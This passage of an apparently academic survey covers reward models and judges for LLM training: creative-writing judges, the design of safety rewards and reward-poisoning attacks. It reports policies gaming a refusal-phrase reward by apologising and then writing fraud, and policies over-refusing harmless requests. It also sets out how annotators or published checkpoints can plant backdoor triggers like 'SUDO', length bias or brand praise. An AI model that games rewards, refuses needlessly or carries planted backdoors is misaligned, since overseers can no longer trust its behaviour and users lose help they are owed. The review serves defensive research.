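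Training can't explain why ready-made judges also did much worse on WritingPreferenceBench than on LitBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% on LitBench but 49.3% on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 70.0% to 56.6%. DeepSeek-R1 did even worse on the English fiction in WritingPreferenceBench, scoring 40.8%. A judge that favours long texts should have found WritingPreferenceBench easier, because the preferred texts there are much longer on average than the rejected ones, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length.

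Disagreement among readers is not a good explanation either. Ying and colleagues accepted a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the direction and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. They don't give an overall rate of agreement, but the preferred English texts averaged 2.9, roughly publishable, and the rejected ones 1.6, roughly predictable or formulaic. One model matched 81.8% of the choices, so the highest attainable score must be at least about that. The judges' preferences probably differ from the annotators'. The annotators marked down formulaic writing, which a language model may not penalise because it is so close to the model's own style.

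Later judges still often disagree with human preferences about writing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. The judges' accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and Kimi-K2.6 55.9%. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but didn't help the others.

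The order of the texts often decided the verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same position both times in 62% of the pairs, which guarantees one right and one wrong verdict, or 50%. If it declared no ties, its overall score implies that it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it held to one text:

0.62 × 0.50 + 0.38 × 0.72 ≈ 0.584.

Reversing the order of the responses changed Kimi-K2.6's choice in only 10.6% of the pairs, but by the same calculation it was right on just 57% of the others. A model can therefore be consistent but inaccurate, and a less consistent one may still be useful if the developer discards every verdict that depends on the order.

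### When written reasoning helps

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective writing may require a model to reason before it scores. Their results support this only modestly. All three generative models write out their reasoning, but the two with 7 billion parameters scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English. Among the 14 judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy.

Fein and colleagues tested written reasoning more directly and found that it lowered accuracy. A generative model trained to name the better story immediately was 78% accurate, while one first trained to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations was 72% accurate. GPT-4.1 itself matched only 70.2% of the forum's preferences, so learning to imitate its reasoning may have moved the model towards GPT-4.1's preferences.

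Reasoning did better in *Rewarding Creativity*, an Alibaba study by Li, Lei and colleagues (2026). Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations for training and another 500 for testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each training pair, and the team kept about 1,400 in which its choice matched the screenwriter's whichever continuation came first. The team trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate these analyses, then trained them with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on pairs labelled by several language models.

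| Qwen2.5 model size | Scalar model | Generative, imitation only | Generative, imitation then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%. With only 500 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about four points either way, so the lead over Claude is less certain than the lead over the scalar models.

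The last stage rewarded whatever reasoning led to the screenwriters' choice, whereas Fein and colleagues trained their model only to copy explanations. This difference could be why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in the other. The training data may partly explain the scalar models' poor results. Li and colleagues describe that data only loosely, and they had perhaps a tenth as many human-labelled pairs as Fein and colleagues, whose scalar model did as well as their best generative one. A generative model can use what it has already learned about stories, while a new scalar output layer has to learn from the labels which features matter.

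### Human stories against AI stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on a harder task, picking the best of four stories. The best existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time. Most scalar models did far worse. ArmoRM reached 49.7%, a Llama-based Skywork model 31.0%, and several scored below the 25% expected by chance.

These figures look low beside LitBench's partly because of the format. If the three rejected stories are equally good and the model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance p of picking the best of four corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of

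3p / (1 + 2p).

GPT-4o's 66.3% corresponds to about 86% accuracy on pairs, and Skywork's 31.0% to about 57%. By this rough conversion, GPT-4o did better than its raw score suggests, while the Skywork model was again close to chance.

The labels are themselves biased. In 509 of the 1,133 groups of stories, annotators only had to confirm that a human-written story was the best. The team dropped another 91 groups in which annotators were unsure. In 394 groups of AI-written stories, people checked a ranking chosen by the votes of four language models and kept it if they couldn't decide, so those labels may favour judges that resemble those four models. Existing models did much worse when the best story was by a human, which is consistent with a preference for AI-written prose.

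Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. At first they used human stories as the preferred examples and AI stories as the rejected ones. That model scored below 30% on the benchmark, perhaps because it had learned to recognise AI prose from surface clues instead of comparing the stories. The team then replaced the human examples with continuations written by an AI that could consult the human original. Targeted training helped again, with the final version built on Qwen3-8B scoring 75.0%, although the same recipe applied to Llama-3.1-8B reached only 61.4%.

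### From test scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues also checked how well their test predicts a reward model's usefulness. They generated 16 answers to each prompt with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, taken before any preference training, and used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest. The reward models' test scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. They also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The last two columns of the table are averages over different sets of benchmarks, so only figures in the same column are comparable. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the benchmarks in the last column.

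| Model that the reward model was built on | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The test identified the bad reward models, some of which the team had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Among decent reward models, higher scores did not lead to better policies, and the reward model with the highest score barely improved the policy. Picking the best of 16 answers is much like the test because the answers are fixed, but PPO changes the policy, which then writes answers unlike those in the test.

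Malik and colleagues attribute the top reward model's failure to its being built on Llama Instruct while the policy came from Tülu. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the checkpoint, which would also reduce dependence on shared files. But a reward model and policy don't always need the same origin. Yin and colleagues made large gains in chat by training Qwen policies with a Skywork model built on Llama, and Amazon trained a GLM policy with one built on Qwen.

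Other researchers have found that general tests predict training results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse policies. Tests closer to the intended use can predict results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that, across GRPO runs with 17 reward models, accuracy on a general multilingual test explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural test explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch between test scores and policy quality a "proxy gap" and reports that its tailored test predicts policy quality better than general tests do.

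For generative reward models, the reasons behind a verdict also matter. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy in picking the winner only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policy. A stricter measure, which also accounts for whether the reward model's reasoning is sound, correlated with policy quality at 0.947 on HelpSteer3. A judge that picks the right story for a bad reason is scored as correct on an ordinary accuracy test, but the same reasoning may lead it to misjudge new writing from the policy.

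Li and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on creative writing because people judged the trained policy's stories. When only the reward differed, the policy trained with the generative model beat the one trained with the scalar model 62.7% of the time. Human readers also preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%; the rest were ties. A reward model that agreed with experts on only 68.3% of pairs was evidently good enough to improve the policy.

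LitBench's scalar model had a higher test score but was less successful with new AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues used it to rank stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the highest-ranked stories with the lowest-ranked. The readers chose the highest-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of a large group should be easier to tell apart than a typical pair, so either readers strongly disagreed with each other or much of the model's skill was specific to Reddit stories.

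The kind of error a reward model makes can matter more than the number of errors. Imagine two models that are each right on 70% of story pairs. One makes scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, so the policy can still improve. The other makes mistakes because it gives higher scores to any story that ends with a moral, and a policy trained on it will learn to end every story that way. Since both get the same score on a fixed test, a developer has to train a policy for a while and have people read what it writes to tell them apart.

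## Why safety training uses learned scores

Safety training uses learned scores because exact checks settle very little about a free-form answer to a risky request. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly got their harm scores from classifiers and from language models that apply written rules. When they used a scalar preference model, it was usually to keep the policy helpful, even though the top Skywork model was nearly always right about safety on RewardBench 2.

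### What an exact check can settle

Suppose a user asks for an email that will get his grandmother's bank to send him her new PIN. A multiple-choice question could ask whether an assistant should write the email, or decline and explain how she can authorise a relative, and a program could mark the response against an answer key. But a policy that picks the right option may still write the email when a user asks for it directly, especially if the request includes a sad story.

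For the open request, a developer might try a keyword check that gives 1 point to any answer containing "sorry". If the policy writes the four answers below, GRPO converts the points into these advantages:

| Answer | Keyword score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear she's unwell. Here's the email", then a convincing fraud | 1 | +1 |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" | 1 | +1 |
| An explanation that this is fraud, with advice on how she can authorise him | 0 | −1 |
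| The fraudulent email on its own | 0 | −1 |

Training now makes the apologetic fraud more likely, and it discourages the best answer as strongly as the plain fraud. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a real version of this test in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They rewarded a policy for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", and it soon earned nearly the maximum reward. Evaluation with a stricter judge showed that the policy had not learned to respond safely.

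*REFLECTOR* (2026) calls this kind of phrase matching brittle and replaces it with an ensemble of harm evaluations. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its evaluation judge to count a disclaimer followed by harmful content as an answer rather than a refusal, which would catch the first email in the table. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) points out that a refusal rate doesn't establish whether the remaining answers are safe or helpful, so even a perfect refusal detector would not measure this.

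A check can do more if someone has already labelled each training prompt as harmful or benign. *AlphaAlign* (2025) defines safety as refusing harmful prompts and complying with benign ones, so all prompts with the same label have the same target. *SAVeR²* (2026) also rewards the reasoning before the answer. If a benign prompt resembles a harmful one, the policy should reason about safety, conclude that the request isn't malicious, and answer it.

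However, some prompts have no right label. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a public show, doing a school project or building explosives. General advice about licensed firing systems suits all three cases, but exact specifications could help someone build explosives. The score therefore has to reflect the content of the answer, the context and whether a refusal was needless.

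### How harm got its own score

The paper behind OpenAI's summary, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, reviews the earlier designs. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) mixed signals about helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF (2023) treated harm as a cost with a limit. Roughly, such a method maximises

helpfulness − λ · harm,

and raises λ while the policy is above the limit. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) broke a written policy into clauses and scored answers against them.

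Later developers kept both the separate harm score and the written rules. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described two scalar models, one for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and one for safety trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The usual loss for such labels applies the logistic function to each score instead of to the difference between two scores. A score of zero therefore means a 50% chance that the answer is safe, whereas zero has no fixed meaning in a Bradley–Terry model. So a scalar safety model doesn't have to be a preference model. DeepSeek-V4 later replaced DeepSeek's scalar models with its own written judgements.

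*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its safety scorer on preferences. The scorer was a scalar model based on Llama 3 8B that learned from experts' choices between answers to adversarial prompts. A larger scalar model scored helpfulness. The safety score had a weight of 0.3 and the helpfulness score had a weight of 0.7. The team then added a third model that predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart.

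The heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since people rarely send a heart to an assistant that refuses their request. Removing such examples with a lightweight safety classifier barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. At the highest weight on hearts, live users sent 28% more of them, but the policy's safety and helpfulness scores fell. A model trained on users' approval alone would have measured harm poorly, and the separate safety score only partly corrected this.

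Some developers still train a general reward model partly on safety examples, as NVIDIA did with the synthetic safety pairs for its Nemotron judge. This is simpler because one judge can handle every prompt. But the developer can no longer adjust a weight to change the balance, and has to change the training pairs or, with the later Nemotron judge, the written principles.

### Safety classifiers as rewards

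A safety classifier labels text instead of comparing answers. Alibaba's classifier, Qwen3Guard, writes one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used it to train Qwen3-4B with two different rewards. The first gave 1 point if the classifier found both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second, a hybrid, started from the score of WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a preference model that rates helpfulness, and capped it:

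- at −10 if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe;
- at −5 if the answer was a refusal.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a working phishing email 3, a flat refusal 1 and advice on reporting a scam 2. The hybrid rewards are −10, −5 and 2, so the policy learns to give the advice. The table shows the results with reasoning switched off. Two other models judged safety, because the policy might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard.

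| Reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Classifier only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

With the classifier alone, refusing was the easiest way to earn the reward. The hybrid nearly eliminated refusals but reduced safety somewhat, and how much depends heavily on the judge. WildGuard classified about 2% of the hybrid policy's answers as unsafe, while the larger Qwen model classified 13.5% as unsafe.

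The refusal column is hard to interpret because Alibaba gives a single refusal rate for a test set of 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. Many of the classifier-only policy's refusals may therefore have been correct. That policy also kept its maths and coding scores, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

Preference scores have no fixed zero, so the caps have the same problem as Amazon's length penalty for Rufus-Air. If a different helpfulness model scored nearly every answer below −10, the caps would rarely apply, and the policy would train almost entirely on helpfulness. Anyone who replaces the helpfulness model has to set the caps again.

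*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful compliance and needless refusal separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason before answering. For harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation service, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. An answer earned the full reward if its highest rating was below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. For harmless prompts, including ones that sound harmful, GRM, an open scalar preference model, scored how well the answer performed the task.

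When the team trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum. The policy's answers got shorter, and it began refusing harmless requests. Many answers to a harmful prompt earn the full safety reward, and a refusal is the easiest to learn. The team then varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. They used four kinds of jailbreak to test safety, and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones to test compliance. More harmful prompts made the policy safer but also more likely to refuse.

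Kim and colleagues also tried GRM as the reward for harmful prompts. The resulting policies had nearly the same trade-off between safety and compliance as those trained with the moderation service, but over a narrower range, so a developer could not make the policy as safe. This is decent evidence that a general preference model can detect harm. In this test, the main advantage of separate rewards was more control over the trade-off, though results from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy may not hold for larger ones.

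Later designs also use classifiers to limit over-refusal. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), the classifier Qwen3Guard gives 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful prompt. A safe response to a sensitive but harmless prompt gets 0.5 points, plus 1.0 if it complies, so a needless refusal gets a third of the full score.

Classifiers define harm differently. Alibaba found that WildGuard agreed well with the labels in one public test set but flagged far too much in another with more permissive labels. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets a developer choose how to treat borderline cases. In Alibaba's own safety training, the classifier-only reward counted these cases as unsafe.

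### Judges that apply written rules

A judge can follow a developer's own definition of harm more closely than a ready-made classifier. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each answer to a safety-related prompt twice, once for how far it complied with the written policy for that kind of request (s) and once for how helpful it was (h). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s.

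Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation and leaves little reward for a refusal that offers nothing else. Suppose a full answer to the firework question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0, whereas averaging the two scores would give it 0.45. A flat refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while general advice with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6.

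Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training on two otherwise matched models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Human reviewers judged the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of answers safe for the model trained with this approach, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and rated a third fewer clearly unsafe. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so these results don't depend on OpenAI's definition of harm.

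On OpenAI's automatic grader, the new approach scored slightly lower for safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although its failures were probably milder. It scored much higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, but some of that gain comes from the grading scale, on which a flat refusal gets the lowest mark. The new approach changed both the reward and the example answers used in fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

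OpenAI's scorers assess every answer for both qualities. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge, with different instructions for harmful and benign prompts. It checks whether the policy refused the harmful ones and penalises needless refusals of the benign ones. LLM-jp-4's judge also had separate instructions for safety.

### Ten questions about one answer

Wang and colleagues break the judgement of harm into ten facets: help with wrongdoing, fraud, hate speech, sexual content involving minors, self-harm, adult sexual content, dangerous medical advice, extremism, political manipulation and misinformation. A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-14B judges the answer once for each facet, and software compares the probabilities it gives to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word:

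score = ln P(Safe) − ln P(Unsafe).

Probabilities of 80% and 20% give a score of ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The answer passes if most facets score above 1.0 and none scores below −0.5. The bank email might pass nine facets, but if "Safe" has only a 20% probability on fraud, that facet scores −1.39 and the whole answer fails. This rule prevents several easy items from outweighing a vital one, as they can in a summed checklist.

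The reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, +1.25 for a safe one, and +2.5 for a safe answer that is also constructive, for instance one that suggests a legal alternative. A curt refusal therefore gets half the reward of a constructive one.

The judge can still be wrong, so the team paired each open request with versions that a program can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), adds a training term that pulls the average reward on the open versions toward the average on the checkable ones. The term strengthens the answers that earned rewards on the open versions when the policy does worse there than on the checkable ones, and weakens them when it does better. AIR doesn't distinguish inflated scores from deserved ones, but the term's small weight limits the damage.

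The team trained Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO and tested it on familiar kinds of prompt and on new ones written by other models. In the "all versions" columns, a request counts only if the policy handled every version of it correctly. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers.

| Model | Familiar, single prompts | Familiar, all versions | New, single prompts | New, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 84.23% | 18.27% | 85.05% | 26.47% |
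| GRPO | 96.92% | 71.15% | 73.04% | 13.73% |
| GRPO, penalising any gap between versions | 82.15% | 35.40% | 62.25% | 8.82% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.46% | 84.62% | 88.24% | 60.78% |

Ordinary GRPO learned the familiar prompts well but rarely handled every version of a new request. Penalising gaps in both directions made the results worse, because the policy can also close a gap by getting worse at the multiple-choice questions. AIR prevents this by holding the checkable score fixed as the target. It worked even with the "I am sorry" reward. The policy earned nearly all of that reward, and the stricter judge's scores showed that it had also learned to respond safely.

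A few exact checks can evidently correct a bad learned reward, at least when someone can write a checkable version of each request. But the safety prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so these accuracy figures don't measure whether the policy also refused harmless requests more often.

### Apertus 1.5: feedback instead of a score

After preference training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model went through a short stage based on the project's charter, in which the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote advice instead of giving a score. For example, if a parent asks how to secretly read a teenager's messages and the model simply refuses, the judge reads the answer and the charter, and might advise the model to acknowledge the parent's worry and discuss the teenager's privacy.

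The training team adds this advice to the original prompt and runs the policy on its own answer again. The advice changes the probability the policy gives each possible word at each point in the answer. Training then corrects the policy at every word, moving its probabilities without the advice toward its probabilities with the advice. This step uses a divergence like the one DeepSeek used to merge its specialists.

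Xu and colleagues used 8,354 safety prompts that raise questions of values, in a stage that took 117 steps and two hours. Its main purpose was to train the policy to follow the charter. When the policy wrote its own feedback, its win rate for following the charter was higher (73.2%, against 67.4% with Qwen as an outside judge), but its mathematics performance fell by roughly 3%. They chose Qwen, which did less damage to other abilities.

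The team skipped this stage for the larger model because early runs made it worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to inconsistent settings in the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. With consistent settings, the stage improved charter alignment by only 2.4% and lowered chat performance by 1.2%. Ordinary preference training, which mixed safety prompts with general ones, had already raised charter alignment by 21.3 points for the larger model and 22.5 for the smaller. Most of the improvement apparently came from using a general judge, though preference training also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

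### Where scalar preference models remain

Safety training seems to rely on scalar preference models less than chat training does. Meta used one specifically for harm, and Amazon used Skywork's general model to score everything in Rufus-Air's last stage, but most of the other recent designs use classifiers or written rules. Classifiers and written rules suit harm better than style because developers can write down much of what they want to forbid. An absolute label also shows whether an answer is acceptable at all, which a preference score can't.

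Scalar preference models still influence safety through the helpfulness half of the reward. In the experiments by Alibaba and by Kim and colleagues, a scalar model rewarded the policy for answering instead of refusing. If that model scored detailed answers to borderline questions too highly, it could push the policy toward harmful answers that the harm classifier missed.

This evidence comes mostly from published experiments on policies with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's evidence is the main exception, but in describing GPT-5's training, OpenAI calls both scorers reward models without specifying whether they write out a judgement or only output a number. Judges of harm are also not necessarily more reliable than preference models. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites a 2026 study in which such judges could perform close to chance on the unusual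 prompts and answers that deliberate attacks produce.

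## Poisoning experiments on reward models, judges and verifiable rewards

Since 2023, researchers have shown that poisoning a small share of the preference data can corrupt a reward model without lowering its ordinary test score. The effect on the policy is much less predictable. In one experiment, corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. In another, a slightly altered reward model greatly changed the policy's answers. Similar attacks also work on post-training that uses DPO, judges or verifiable rewards.

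### Three ways in

An attacker can poison the preference data, which developers often buy from annotators or download. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants a policy that behaves safely until a user types that word. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the annotator can change labels but not prompts, and wants the policy to write longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by the token. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds new pairs to a public dataset so that the policy will praise or criticise a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, without needing a trigger.

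An attacker can also train a faulty reward model and publish the checkpoint, which a developer whose own data is clean may then download. Among the early experiments, *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this, because the victim uses a reward model supplied by the attacker. But the attacker in *BadGPT* can also supply the training algorithm and put the trigger into the training prompts, which someone who only uploads a checkpoint can't do.

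The prompts used in reinforcement learning are the third route for poisoning, and they also limit the other two. Suppose a reward model favours harmful answers only when the prompt contains "SUDO", the secret word in Rando and Tramèr's main experiments. If none of the developer's prompts contain that word, the reward model scores answers normally throughout training, and the policy isn't rewarded for learning the backdoor. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, including the trigger. Someone who downloads only the checkpoint will usually use other prompts. A poisoned checkpoint is therefore more dangerous if its trigger appears in ordinary prompts, as a topic or a company's name would, or if it has no trigger.

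### How a false bonus reaches the policy

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, restate the known solution, which has the same form as the Apertus training target from 2025. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each answer y the probability

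policy(y) = start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where start(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose that someone has tampered with the reward model so that it adds a bonus b to every answer that recommends a certain brand. The probability of each of those answers gains an extra factor of exp(b/β) before the division by Z. Other answers gain nothing. Z changes too, but it divides both groups equally, so it cancels out when one group's total probability is divided by the other's. That ratio is the odds of a recommendation, so

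odds with the bonus = exp(b/β) × odds without it.

If b is 1 and β is 0.5, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. A behaviour with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying these odds by 7.4 gives 0.0746, a probability of about 7%. A bonus of 1 is not very large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people choose the answer with the brand over an otherwise equal one.

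The result depends heavily on how common the behaviour would have been and on the size of b compared with β.

| Probability without the bonus | b/β = 2 | b/β = 5 | b/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

"Without the bonus" refers to the policy that the same training would have produced with an unpoisoned reward. That policy may differ from the starting model. If the unpoisoned reward takes 1 point off harmful answers, a false bonus of 1 only cancels that penalty. The policy is then as harmful as it was before training, which is bad but not as bad as the table might suggest.

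The derivation assumes that training finds the best possible policy, that β stays fixed, and that every answer with the behaviour gets the same bonus on the prompts in question. Real training usually stops well before the optimum. It also learns only from answers that the policy writes, so a bonus for an answer that never appears has no direct effect. Amazon's last training stage for Rufus-Air scored about 111,000 answers, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would have had roughly a 10% chance of appearing even once.

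GRPO adds another obstacle because it compares answers within a group. If the policy writes five answers to each prompt and 1% of its answers show the behaviour, about 95% of the groups contain no example of it. If all five answers show it, the bonus raises every score equally and cancels out.

Real training can also go further than the example. Some developers use almost no drift penalty, which makes β close to zero and the multiplier enormous. The length of training and the rest of the reward then set the limit. A neural network may also apply a habit learned on some prompts to others, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately.

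### What the early experiments found

The four early experiments measured different things, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Data corrupted | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger fell from 73.3% to 42.5% | Backdoor needed about 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% | Accuracy with the trigger fell to 28.2% | Harmful answers when the trigger was present |
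| Wang and colleagues | 5% | Scored the longer answer higher in 50.2% of pairs, up from 41.5% | Longer answers than the clean policy's on 73.1% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6% | Preferred planted answers to good ones 80–95% of the time | Attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases |
| Shi and colleagues | 10% | Trigger worked 97.2% of the time | Trigger worked 98.4% of the time |

Rando and Tramèr trained reward models and policies from Llama 2 on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Corrupting 212 conversations, or 0.5%, was enough to make the 7-billion-parameter reward model score the harmful answer higher in most pairs with the trigger. The backdoor emerged in the policy only at 5% corruption, although at 4% the reward model was already right on only 30.4% of triggered pairs, nearly as bad as at 5%. The corruption rate needed was about the same for policies with 7 and 13 billion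 parameters.

The reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the policy will learn. More corrupted data widens the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless answers, which acts like a larger b, and puts more triggered prompts into reinforcement learning. Accuracy barely reflects either effect. With 3% of the data corrupted, a second pass of reinforcement learning made the attack work, though less effectively. Limiting the attack to a single topic, murder, also made it work at 3%, but that backdoor hardly spread to other topics. Rando and Tramèr think corrupting 5% of the data may be impractical for an attacker, and suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree.

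Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their method, RankPoison, picks which labels to flip so that the reward model will favour longer answers without getting noticeably worse at recognising harm. The clean reward model tended to prefer shorter answers. The poisoned one was only indifferent to length, and its accuracy on safety fell by only one point. Yet the policy's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. Randomly flipping the same number of labels, among pairs where the shorter answer had won, raised the average to only 74.

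A small change in the reward model probably had such a visible effect for two reasons. A policy can always write a few more words, so it doesn't have to produce a rare answer by chance before the reward model can encourage it. The altered preference also applies to every prompt. Another version of the attack was meant to lengthen answers only to questions that began with "How". The poisoned policy wrote more than the clean one on 70% of those questions and 54% of the others. Unlike "SUDO", a word like "How" will appear in almost any developer's prompts.

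Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two public datasets to plant praise or criticism of each of six targets. They trained the policy by best-of-N sampling, in which it wrote 32 answers to each prompt and learned to imitate the one the reward model chose. After three rounds, in most of the attempts at praise, the policy praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it, which any tester would notice. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases the policy produced it at most 3% of the time.

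The policy had also imitated some of the planted answers before the reward model was involved, so these results don't isolate the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attack through the reward model alone would probably need a policy that already mentions the target in the desired way in more than 5.3% of its answers. Best-of-32 sampling helps explain a threshold of this kind. At 5.3%, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains the mention is

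1 − 0.947³² ≈ 0.82.

At 0.1%, it is about 3%, and even a thoroughly corrupted reward model can only choose from the answers it is given. The 5.3% threshold comes from one family of models, so anything below it may still be unsafe.

Shi and colleagues report almost no gap between the reward model and the policy, but their task was very easy to corrupt. GPT-2, a small model by 2023 standards, had to label film reviews as positive or negative. With only two sensible answers, the policy will soon try the one the attacker wants. The experiment shows that a backdoor can pass from a reward model to a policy, but it is weak evidence that the same would happen in open-ended chat.

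### Why guarantees for DPO stop short of RLHF

Yang, Xu and Lai work out how many false labels a simplified form of DPO can withstand. In this form, the policy scores each answer by multiplying fixed features by learned weights. Their analysis relies on the fact that, under the Bradley–Terry loss, flipping a pair's label changes its pull on the weights by the same amount whatever the model predicts. If the model gives the chosen answer an 88% chance of winning, the pair pulls the weights toward that answer with a strength of 0.12. After the flip, it pulls toward the other answer with a strength of 0.88. At 60%, the strengths are 0.40 and 0.60. The total change is always 1, multiplied by β and by the difference between the two answers' features.

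Each flip therefore pushes the weights by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker who wants a particular policy has to find flips whose pushes add up to the right total. If g is the strength with which the clean data pull away from the attacker's target, an exact attack needs at least

g / (2β)

flips. With g = 10 and β = 1, that means at least five. Yang, Xu and Lai also derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed, so a developer could in principle certify a dataset as safe against, say, 20 false labels.

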